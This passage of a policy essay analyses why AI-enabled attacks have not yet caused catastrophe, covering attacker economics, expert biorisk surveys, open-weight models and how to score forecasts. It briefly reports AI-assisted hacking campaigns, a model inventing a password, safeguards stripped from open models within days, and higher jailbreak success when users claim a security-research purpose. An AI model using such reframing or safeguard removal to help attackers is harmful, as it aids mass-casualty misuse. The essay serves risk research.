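Suppose an attack costs $1 per target, works on one person in 1,000 and brings in $500 each time it works. Trying it on a million people would cost $1 million and bring in $500,000, so criminals would have no financial reason to do it. If AI cut the cost to ten cents per target, the attack would make a profit of $400,000. A thousand people who would otherwise have lost nothing would then lose $500 each.

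Cheaper attacks should therefore lead to many more victims, but not necessarily to larger losses for each. Anthropic similarly concludes from its own cases that AI lowers attackers' costs but leaves the possible payoffs largely unchanged, so targets that were barely worth attacking become worthwhile. This would produce a rapid rise in reported incidents without a catastrophe, which is what has happened so far.

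The model is less reassuring when many organisations depend on the same supplier, because one break-in can reach all of them, as happened to the 200 customers in the ShinyHunters case, and the losses add up within a single incident. NotPetya began with a compromised update to one Ukrainian accounting program. The model also assumes that attackers want a profit, so it is little help in predicting attacks by governments or anyone else willing to pay to cause damage.

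### What carries over to biology

Hackers adopted AI quickly because they had a motive and their work required no physical steps. If AI ever makes producing a pathogen as easy as breaking into a computer network, people who already want to use one are unlikely to take years to notice. GTG-1002's success is also relevant to biological tests, because a model that cannot complete a project alone may still be enough for someone who can correct its mistakes.

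Florêncio and Herley's point about alternatives also applies to terrorists, who mostly use guns and bombs. The point about averages does not, because a fraudster needs an attack to make money on average across thousands of attempts, while someone who wants mass death needs to succeed only once and may not care about the cost.

Mistakes are much harder to detect and recover from in biology than in hacking. When Claude made up a password, GTG-1002's operators could discover the error by trying it. A beginner who follows bad advice about growing cells might lose weeks and never learn which step went wrong. Hackers can also benefit from partial success, as GTG-1002 did by breaking into a handful of its 30 targets, whereas most of the work of making a virus is useless to an attacker if the last step fails.

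These differences make a biological catastrophe harder to cause, but it would also be harder to stop. Vaccines take months at best, while a software company can send a fix to millions of computers within days. Deaths are also permanent, whereas the company's customers can restore lost files.

AI-assisted hacking is common, and no AI-assisted biological catastrophe is known. This contrast does not prove that laboratory work is the bottleneck, because it would be much the same if laboratory work were easy and almost nobody wanted to spread disease.

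## What experts estimate, with and without safeguards

Researchers have no biological catastrophe to study, so they have asked experts how likely one is and how their answers would change if AI were more capable or safeguards were stronger. These conditional estimates suggest which explanation the experts rely on. An expert who thinks hardly anyone wants to cause an epidemic should barely raise their estimate on hearing that AI has made it easier, while one who thinks safeguards are holding attackers back should raise it a great deal when asked to imagine the safeguards gone.

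### Biologists and biosecurity specialists

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 specialists in biology or biosecurity and 22 generalists who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The specialists included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at think tanks. Most had doctorates, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work.

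Everyone estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then gave new estimates for 13 scenarios in which AI had shown a particular ability by early 2026, and for scenarios with added protection.

The median specialist put the chance at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting experiments. Some other abilities raised it by about as much, and the generalists' answers were similar.

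In another scenario, where AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, the median specialist put the risk at 1.25%, or 0.4% with two safeguards in place. One safeguard combined a requirement that the most advanced models be closed with defences against jailbreaks. The other legally required DNA suppliers in major economies to screen their customers and orders. Some summaries quote the 0.4% straight after the 1.5%, but they come from different scenarios.

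By these figures, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the yearly risk and the two measures remove 0.85. The specialists therefore expected strong protection to cancel about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds, or two-thirds of the total risk. These fractions are approximate, because subtracting one group's median from another's does not give the change that a typical respondent expected.

These estimates do not directly support the safeguards explanation, because the specialists were judging safeguards that do not exist. No rule requires the most advanced models to stay closed, and in 2026 the best downloadable models were only months behind. An unknown part of the fall in their estimates also comes from DNA screening, which does not depend on AI companies. The specialists think strong safeguards would be valuable once AI is dangerous, but they could also think that today's refusals have prevented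 nothing.

Even if half of non-experts could make influenza virus, the median specialist would put the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic at only 1.25%, or about one every 80 years. Righetti assumes that about 1% of science graduates could make such a virus now, so the number of capable people would grow far more than the risk, which would only quadruple. The specialists must therefore believe that very few of the newly capable people would try, or that most attempts would fail after the laboratory work.

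### How much of the risk comes from beginners?

A follow-up survey can be used to estimate how much of the risk forecasters attribute to beginners. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe how 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the result of the large laboratory trial of novices. The same people also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or causes at least $1 trillion in damage.

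They also said what they would think if a repeat of the trial with newer models had various results.

| Novices with AI who complete the core tasks | Median estimate of an outbreak in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

A fivefold rise in novices' success roughly doubles the estimated risk. The three answers lie almost on a straight line, and extending it to the point where no novice succeeds gives a risk of a little under 0.2%. If that rough extrapolation is fair, more than half of the 0.3% would have to come from trained scientists, states and laboratory accidents, which this survey counted as human-caused. Refusals that deterred every novice would leave most of that risk in place.

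The forecasters' reaction to the real result fits this. After learning that AI had not helped novices complete the core tasks, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimated probability of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Most of them treated a trial of what beginners could do in 2025 as evidence about a fairly small part of the danger.

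### Errors in both directions

The specialists in the 2025 survey greatly underestimated how fast AI would improve. Most expected the abilities they were considering to arrive between 2030 and 2040, but OpenAI's o3 model matched the top virologists by April 2025, within months of the survey. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, AI could probably also answer long questions about creating biological threats, another of the listed abilities.

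Forecasters made the opposite mistake on the laboratory trial. The median forecaster in the follow-up expected 12% of novices to complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI as well. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%, while superforecasters gave 8% and 16%. After years of doing this work, virologists may have forgotten how hard it is to learn. But there were only 17 of them, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

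The follow-up survey suggests that experts do not now put the risk at 1.5% a year, even though o3 met the condition attached to that figure. The survey began in August 2025 at the earliest, after o3's result, and asked mostly about the same kind of event, but its median for 2028 was still 0.3%. Its respondents may have been a more sceptical group, or unaware of the result.

A better reason for caution is that novices with access to o3 in the laboratory trial did not complete the core tasks more often than those without it. The specialists probably imagined that an AI able to match top virologists on a test would be more useful in the laboratory than o3 was. Their 1.5% may be a sensible estimate for that future AI.

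The forecasters may now have overcorrected. After seeing the result, they expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The 2026 estimate implies almost no progress in a year when models improved greatly on other tests. It could be right if physical skill is the obstacle, but experts' past forecasts of AI progress give little reason to trust it.

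### The survey of AI specialists

Researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked a much broader question between September and November 2025. They recruited 272 experts on AI risk from 37 countries for a Delphi study, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of these, 214 completed all three rounds.

The study covered 24 risks from AI, and each expert estimated only those in their own field. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it might cause by September 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts did this once for a "business as usual" future and again for one in which governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the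 risks.

Experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5% under business as usual and 12% with extra safeguards. This category includes accidents and AI systems that act against human wishes. The weapons and cyberattacks category is closer to misuse because it covers people deliberately using AI as a tool, although it also includes states and autonomous weapons. The average estimates for that category were 21% and 12%.

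| Group and event | Without added measures | With added measures | Share of total risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute specialists: large human-caused epidemic in 2028, if AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 0.4% | 68% |
| AI specialists: catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by 2030 | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| AI specialists: catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks by 2030 | 21% | 12% | 43% |

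AI specialists thus expect further measures, which nobody has yet taken, to remove a little under half of the risk, lowering it from 21% to 12%. One wrote that even with safety measures, "the potential for catastrophic misuse remains". Their figures are even less informative about whether safeguards have worked so far, because the business-as-usual scenario already includes companies' existing refusals, classifiers and monitoring.

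The researchers also described those measures only briefly, to avoid steering the answers, and acknowledge that respondents may have imagined different policies. The average severity rating fell by a similar amount for each of the 24 risks, between 0.36 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale. Mitigation might help about equally against such different problems, but respondents may simply have lowered every estimate somewhat because they were told that people were trying harder.

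The 21% also leaves out nearly every attack that would qualify as a misuse catastrophe by its deaths, because a million deaths is 20,000 times the number required. The financial threshold may be easier to reach than it looks. The researchers raised it from $10 billion to $100 billion because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, which suggests that the threshold applies to the combined damage from many incidents. An expert could therefore expect several years of ordinary AI-assisted hacking to add up to a catastrophe, even if no single attack cost a billion dollars.

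### Do biologists and AI researchers disagree?

The AI specialists gave much higher estimates than the biology specialists, but the two groups answered different questions in these surveys. The biology specialists considered only epidemics, while the AI specialists also had to consider hacking, other weapons and financial losses. If the risk were constant, the AI specialists' 21% chance over five years would be about 4.6% a year, which is 15 times the biology specialists' 0.3% and three times their 1.5%.

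The two surveys also summarise answers differently. The AI survey reports averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the biology survey reports medians. If nine out of ten people say 1% and the tenth says 90%, the average is about 10% and the median is 1%.

Recruitment could add to the gap, because the AI survey drew on people who work on AI risk, some of whom had nominated themselves. Its researchers acknowledge that such people may be unusually concerned. Even with mitigation, the estimated chance of catastrophe was at least 5% for all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content. Respondents who were unsure may also have put a few of their points in the top level out of caution, which would inflate every estimate.

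The evidence that specialists and skilled forecasters give different estimates is somewhat better. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, an analysis of an earlier forecasting tournament, found that superforecasters generally gave lower chances of biological catastrophe than experts on biological risk. The expert group was small, and the organisers had chosen some of its members because they studied catastrophic risks. But in the 2025 survey of biology specialists, specialists and skilled forecasters gave similar answers about the effect of AI.

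Experts in the same group can disagree by much more than any of these gaps. In the follow-up survey, a quarter of respondents put the chance of an outbreak in 2028 at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more. Those two figures differ by a factor of 200. As annual rates, they equal one outbreak every 20,000 years and one every century. Individual experts are also unsure of their own estimates. The reviewers of Righetti's model gave a typical 90% range of 0.01% to 1% a year for an epidemic caused by a very small group without better AI, and 0.1% to 3.3% with it.

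Parry and colleagues found that respondents' forecasts of an outbreak were much closer together when they answered again. By then, they had seen both the trial's result and one another's forecasts. The result gave them a reason to agree, but people also move towards a group's opinion without learning anything new about the subject, so the narrower range is weak evidence that the forecasts had become more accurate.

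AI specialists also disagree about which risks are most worrying. All 272 could choose up to three, and only 27% picked the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks.

### How far to trust the estimates

These experts know about the same few attacks, laboratory trials and capability tests as everyone else. Some have also shaped the debate that the surveys are meant to assess. Casper and Manheim, whose views on misuse are well known, co-wrote the AI specialists' study with many others. When a survey's results match the warnings, that may be partly because some of the same people contributed to both.

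Nobody can check these estimates against events soon enough to be useful. Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 10% likely happen about a tenth of the time. Testing their calibration on events they call 0.3% likely would take hundreds of comparable forecasts. If 2028 passes without an epidemic, forecasters who said 0.005% and those who said 1% will both seem to have been right.

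Researchers can test forecasters on questions that resolve sooner, then look at what the most accurate ones predict for the rare event. Parry and colleagues did this with the 15 people who best predicted the laboratory trial. Their median estimate of the chance of an outbreak was 0.18% before they saw the trial's result and 0.10% afterwards, compared with 0.3% and 0.2% for the whole group. This is a reason to lean towards the lower estimates, but only slightly, because someone can know how beginners cope with growing cells without having any special insight into who wants to start an epidemic.

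Similar surveys have a discouraging record. According to Righetti's review of earlier forecasts, experts surveyed for US senator Richard Lugar in 2005 put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. Insurgents in Iraq set off bombs containing chlorine in 2007, so whether such an attack occurred depends on whether crude weapons like these count. Formal models do not make forecasts reliable either. Righetti notes that Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, two scholars of nuclear terrorism, used similar models and reached vastly different conclusions.

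## Observations that would tell the explanations apart

Events less extreme than an epidemic happen often enough to study, and some of them should turn out differently depending on why no catastrophe has occurred. The table shows what to expect from six observations if one explanation accounts for nearly all of the absence of catastrophes. "No prediction" means that either result would fit that explanation.

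| Observation | Safeguards | Few attackers | Bottleneck | Slow adoption | Not yet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model reaches an ability so far found only in guarded models | Serious attempts rise within a year or two | Hardly any attempts | Some attempts, which fail at the practical work | Little change for several years | Attempts begin only if this was the missing ability |
| Researchers repeat laboratory trials with each model generation | Novices do much better with safeguards off than on | No prediction | AI's advantage stays small | No prediction | AI's advantage grows |
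| Investigators sort foiled plots by the stage at which they failed | Many stall after refusals or bans | Few serious plots at any stage | Most fail at making or releasing the weapon | Plotters seldom used AI for anything new | Plotters followed AI advice that was wrong or incomplete |
| Companies find out whether banned users stop or move elsewhere | Most stop, or settle for much worse help | Few were dangerous | They move and still fail | They return to older methods | They move but find no model good enough |
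| Bombings, as more bombers plan with AI | Rise, because safeguards against bomb plots are weak | Stay flat | Rise, because bombs need no laboratory | Rise slowly | Rise, because AI can already help |
| The delay between an ability and its first misuse | Short, counted from the first unguarded model | Long for mass killing, short for profitable crime | Long for laboratory work, short for software | Stays at several years | Short for every ability |

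### When an open model catches up

An open-weight release is the most direct test of the safeguards explanation because it removes refusals, monitoring and bans together without changing motives or laboratory work.

Someone first has to establish that the model can help with catastrophic misuse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that assessors should judge an open model by what a well-resourced user could get out of it with further training, not by how it behaves as released. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that such training costs a few thousand dollars at most. Tech Against Terrorism found that new open models lose their safeguards in under three days on average, according to the Bulgarian broadcaster BNT. The test period can therefore begin at release, but only if somebody has checked what the model can do. CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* notes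 that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models without presenting evaluations comparable to those for a similarly capable model released weeks earlier. Without such checks, two years without a catastrophe might only mean that the model was too weak to help.

Suppose an analyst considers the safeguards, few-attackers and bottleneck explanations equally likely before such a release. She counts an attempt as serious if somebody starts gathering materials or doing the work. She puts the chance of no serious attempt within two years at 0.2 if safeguards were holding attackers back, 0.9 if there are few attackers, and 0.6 if practical bottlenecks are the main obstacle, since some people who expect to fail will never start. These numbers are invented. To update, she multiplies each explanation's starting probability by the chance of what happened under that explanation, then divides each result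 by their total so the probabilities add up to 100%.

| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of no attempt | Product | Probability after no attempt | Probability after at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | 0.333 | 0.2 | 0.067 | 12% | 62% |
| Few attackers | 0.333 | 0.9 | 0.300 | 53% | 8% |
| Bottleneck | 0.333 | 0.6 | 0.200 | 35% | 31% |

Either result would change her view of safeguards and of how many attackers there are, but the probability she gives the bottleneck explanation would stay close to one third. She would need other evidence to test that explanation.

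In practice, she would only know that nobody had reported an attempt. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all attempts, if there were any, stayed secret. The chance of hearing about none is then 60% if the safeguards explanation is right (20% plus half of 80%), 95% if the few-attackers explanation is right, and 80% if the bottlenecks explanation is right. After two years with no reported attempts, the probabilities of the three explanations would be 26%, 40% and 34%. If the chance of secrecy were 90%, all three would stay within two percentage points of where they started.

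The chance that attempts stay secret may also differ between explanations, because a failed attempt in a home laboratory is easier to hide than a successful attack. If the chance that every attempt stayed secret were 20% under safeguards, 50% under few attackers and 80% under bottlenecks, the probabilities of these explanations would be 16%, 43% and 41%, respectively. The absence of known attempts would then hardly help distinguish a shortage of attackers from many incompetent ones.

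Her figure of 0.2 also assumes that safeguards were preventing about four attempts every five years. Someone who thinks they prevent one attempt a decade would put the chance of two quiet years at 0.82. Under the original calculation, which assumes no secrecy, two quiet years would leave this weaker version of the safeguards explanation with a probability of 35%, slightly higher than before. Supporters of the explanation therefore need to say, before the model comes out, how many attempts they expect.

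The slow-adoption explanation would survive two quiet years almost untouched, since its supporters expect a delay of several years anyway.

### Trials, plots and banned users

Repeating the laboratory trial of novices with newer models would help separate the bottleneck and not-yet explanations. If AI still gave novices only a small advantage while models kept improving on written tests, physical skill would probably be the obstacle. The trials could also test safeguards if researchers added a group using models with safeguards switched on. They cannot test the few-attackers or slow-adoption explanations, because the researchers recruit the participants and give them the models.

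Six trials as large as the first would together include roughly enough people to detect a doubling of the odds of success. But pooling their results would hide any change from one generation to the next, which the repeats are meant to find. Each trial should therefore be larger, or include tasks that more beginners can finish. Detecting a bigger jump takes fewer people. By an ordinary calculation, a trial with somewhat over 100 people in each group would usually detect the rise from 1% to 11% in Righetti's scenario.

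Foiled plots could be evidence of both motive and difficulty. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* splits the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into how often people try, how often they succeed and how severe the result is. It expresses more confidence that non-great-power conflict will raise the success rate than that it will raise the other two. A list of foiled plots would give a minimum number of attempts, and the stage each plot reached would show what made success hard. Chat records could show whether a plotter received bad advice or failed to carry out good advice, which would help distinguish the not-yet explanation from the bottleneck explanation.

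Police are more likely to hear of someone who recruits a friend or buys something traceable than of someone who gives up after a chatbot refuses, so a list of foiled plots leaves out many of the people whom safeguards might have stopped. Police also try to intervene before a plotter finishes, so investigators should record what the plotter had already managed to do as well as how the plot ended.

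Nobody seems to have measured what banned users do next. Anthropic's case of the scientists who moved to other companies' models after a ban shows that some users switch, but not how often. Some people could get help without switching by hiding their purpose. According to BNT, mainstream models gave useful answers to 1.9% of Tech Against Terrorism's requests when the user openly stated a terrorist purpose, and to 16.9% when the user claimed to be doing security research.

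A company could study the effect of bans without deliberately leaving dangerous users active. If it bans every account above a certain risk score, the accounts just above and just below that score should be similar, so comparing what the two groups do next would give an estimate of the effect. This would require companies to find a way to recognise the same person on one another's systems while protecting privacy. The estimate would apply to borderline accounts, not the most determined users. Attacks are too rare to use as the measure, so researchers would have to count further requests for dangerous help.

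### Bombings and delays

Researchers should follow the total number of bombings and the share of bomb plots that succeed, rather than the number of bombers who have used a chatbot, which could rise just because more people use chatbots every year. Bombings and bomb plots are common enough in some countries for trends to show. If a country averages 20 bombings a year and they occur independently, it would see 30 or more in only about 2% of years by chance. Real bombings come in campaigns, so the counts vary more and a trend would take longer to confirm.

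A former Boko Haram commander told Juelich that "trial and error can kill you", whereas "AI gives you accuracy". If he is right, fewer bombs should fail or explode too early as groups adopt AI. War on the Rocks (2026) predicts that non-state groups will carry out relatively simple attacks with increasingly autonomous weapons, and that the ability to choose targets will matter more than catastrophic scale. A rise in such attacks would weaken the few-attackers explanation, at least for conventional violence, because it would mean that some people had been willing to attack but lacked help.

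A flat number of bombings would fit the few-attackers explanation, but it could also result from better policing, or from chatbots adding little to what bombers could already find. The bottleneck explanation's prediction is also less clear than the table suggests, because building a bomb requires manual skill. Someone who believes that practical skill is always the hard part could therefore expect no rise, but they should state that prediction in advance.

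The delay between models gaining an ability and someone first misusing it is the best measure of slow adoption, but both dates are uncertain. GTG-1002's intrusions came before any model completed AISI's simulated network attack, so the delay was negative if that test marks the start. Casper expects that an open model might match Mythos 5's hacking skills around Christmas 2026, which would give a clearer start date. If criminals used such a model for attacks within weeks of its release, that would be evidence against slow adoption among hackers and for the idea that restrictions on the strongest models had been delaying attacks.

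Fast misuse in hacking and slow misuse in biology would fit both the few-attackers and bottleneck explanations. Illegal drug-making might tell them apart, because it requires practical chemistry and many people want to profit from it. If novices with chatbots soon began making drugs that used to require a trained chemist, practical skill would be a weaker barrier than the bottleneck explanation implies, at least in chemistry.

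Past delays cannot rule out a sudden change. In a Hudson Institute paper, Broekaret and Clarke base their expectations of Islamic State on how jihadists took up earlier technologies. But they also tell counterterrorism agencies not to overlook open-source AI or rare, extreme "Black Swan events".

### The Belfer Center's forecast

The Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026) on 15 October. The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur. In the Harvard Gazette, Casper forecast that a very large AI-enabled terrorism incident would probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards, because these models have the weakest protection.

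The forecast that a major attack would come through an open or poorly guarded model cannot be tested until an attack happens. If one came through a well-guarded closed model, the forecast would have failed, and this would be more informative than a success. Suppose that 95% of major attacks would come through open or poorly guarded models if strong safeguards work, and perhaps 60% if safeguards make no difference and attackers use whatever is popular. A first attack through a weak model would then be only 1.6 times as likely if safeguards work as if they make no difference, while one through a well-guarded model would be 8 times as likely if they make no difference as if they work. An attack through a well-guarded model would also suggest that restricting open models could not have prevented it.

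These numbers are invented too, and a single failure would not refute a forecast qualified by "probably". The greater danger is that after an attack, people would conclude from the failed safeguards that the model had been poorly guarded. The forecast would then be true by definition whenever the attacker used a closed model. Graders can avoid this by using ratings from before the attack, such as FAR.AI's estimates of what it costs to break each model. They would also need to know which model the attacker used, which could be hard, since former Boko Haram members told Juelich, a co-author of the pre-mortem, that their group had used six.

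### Who holds the data

Researchers can already use some public data, including databases of AI-assisted hacking, the results of laboratory trials and tests of downloadable models, but the most useful records are private. AI companies know which requests they refused, which accounts they banned and often what those users had asked before. Homeland Security Newswire's *Guardrails Under Test* objects that developers measure safety privately, against their own standards, and need not publish the results. Companies have good reasons to protect users' privacy and to hide how their defences work, but they could publish totals, such as how many banned accounts came back within a month.

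Companies that release open-weight models know much less about how people use them. A hosting site can count downloads, but no company has the logs needed to confirm how rarely terrorists use unrestricted models.

Police and intelligence agencies have the best records of plots, including seized phones and laptops. They could publish an anonymised table showing how far each plotter had got, whether they had used AI and whether it had refused to help. Prosecutors may object while cases are open, and agencies will worry about revealing their methods, but neither objection should apply to a delayed summary of closed cases.

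Governments also keep test results to themselves. GAO labelled the four chatbots it tested A to D, so outsiders cannot tell which company's model produced which plan, as Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* points out. Publishing the prompts would have helped attackers, but because GAO withheld them, nobody else can repeat the test exactly on newer models. A June 2026 executive order required American agencies to set up a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities, so outsiders may never learn when a model passed a threshold.

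Bomb plots and other ordinary attacks would be the easiest kind to count, but government testing seems to cover them least. American agreements for testing models before release cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to Homeland Security Newswire, and there appear to be no plans to measure systematically how models respond to people who ask for help with terrorism. GNET (2026) likewise finds that Microsoft's testing agreements with the British and American governments do not appear to treat extremism as a distinct threat.

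### What nobody should test, and what nobody can

The clearest test of safeguards would be to remove them for a random half of users and compare the number of attacks by each group. No company could justify risking deaths to improve an estimate. Releasing a dangerous open model to see what happened would be worse, because the developer could never withdraw it. Researchers also should not recruit people with violent intentions for an uplift trial or let novices practise on a dangerous pathogen.

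Randomly adding protection is easier to defend than randomly removing it. If a company plans to introduce a new classifier everywhere but cannot do so at once, it could introduce it region by region in a random order. Comparing the regions would show whether the classifier reduced dangerous requests or only pushed users to reword them. Researchers can also study open-weight releases that happen anyway.

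Even perfect records would miss people who were deterred before they tried anything. Someone might think about asking a chatbot for help with an attack, assume that the company would call the police, and drop the idea, leaving no refused request, banned account or foiled plot. An outsider could not tell this person from someone who never wanted to attack, so safeguards could partly explain what looks like a shortage of attackers. Interviews with convicted plotters might reveal how many had worried about monitoring, but they would leave out anyone who gave up because of that worry.

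Researchers also cannot observe what a particular person would have done if a chatbot had answered. They can estimate the average effect of bans across many users, but they cannot identify a user who would otherwise have caused a catastrophe. Nobody can settle the strongest claim for safeguards, that they prevented a specific disaster, unless an attacker confesses and convincingly explains why they gave up.

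### How to word a warning so that it can be scored

Vague warnings about terrorism are an old problem. Righetti quotes a 2012 description of much of the field's forecasting as "rather vague and imprecise predictions". His own thresholds are far better, because he words them as the results of trials that somebody could run. A warning about an attack needs a few more details:

- the event, with a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage
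- a deadline and a probability
- what AI must have contributed, compared with a search engine or a human adviser
- who will decide whether it happened, and on what evidence
- any condition, such as "without new safeguards", together with a test of whether that condition held

For example, a forecaster could write: "If an independent trial finds by the end of 2027 that the best downloadable model at least doubles novices' success in the laboratory, there is a 5% chance that by the end of 2029 a biological or chemical attack will kill more than 50 people, and a court or public inquiry will find that AI materially helped the attackers make the weapon." If no trial finds that result, the forecast is void and counts neither for nor against the forecaster.

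Some warnings are conditional, such as the Graham-Talent commission's "unless the world community acts". A forecaster can account for the condition by giving one probability if governments take specified measures and another if they don't, and setting a date to check whether they did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey that similarly asked for estimates under different scenarios of AI progress, to isolate part of the risk that rapid progress adds.

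The Brier score is a simple way to score such forecasts. It is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 and no event as 0, so lower scores are better. If no attack occurs, a forecast of 50% scores 0.25, one of 5% scores 0.0025 and one of 1% scores 0.0001. One period without an attack therefore counts clearly against the 50% forecast but barely separates the other two. The two more cautious forecasters should also predict outcomes that are less unlikely and resolve sooner, such as how many AI-assisted chemical plots police will report in a year, or whether an open model will complete a particular hacking test.

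Some critics distrust precise-looking numbers for these risks, as in Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*. That is a good reason to publish the assumptions and a range, but nobody can score a warning that doesn't include a probability. Readers can treat an estimate of 5% as the forecaster's opinion without believing that anyone has measured the risk.

Sceptics' predictions should also be testable. The same article predicts that new risks will look much more like old ones than people generally acknowledge, and CSIS expects AI to change terrorism only gradually. Almost any outcome short of a plague could fit those descriptions. CSIS could make its prediction testable by saying, for instance, that bombs and guns will still account for at least 80% of terrorist attacks in 2030, and that no AI-assisted attack before then will kill more than 50 people.
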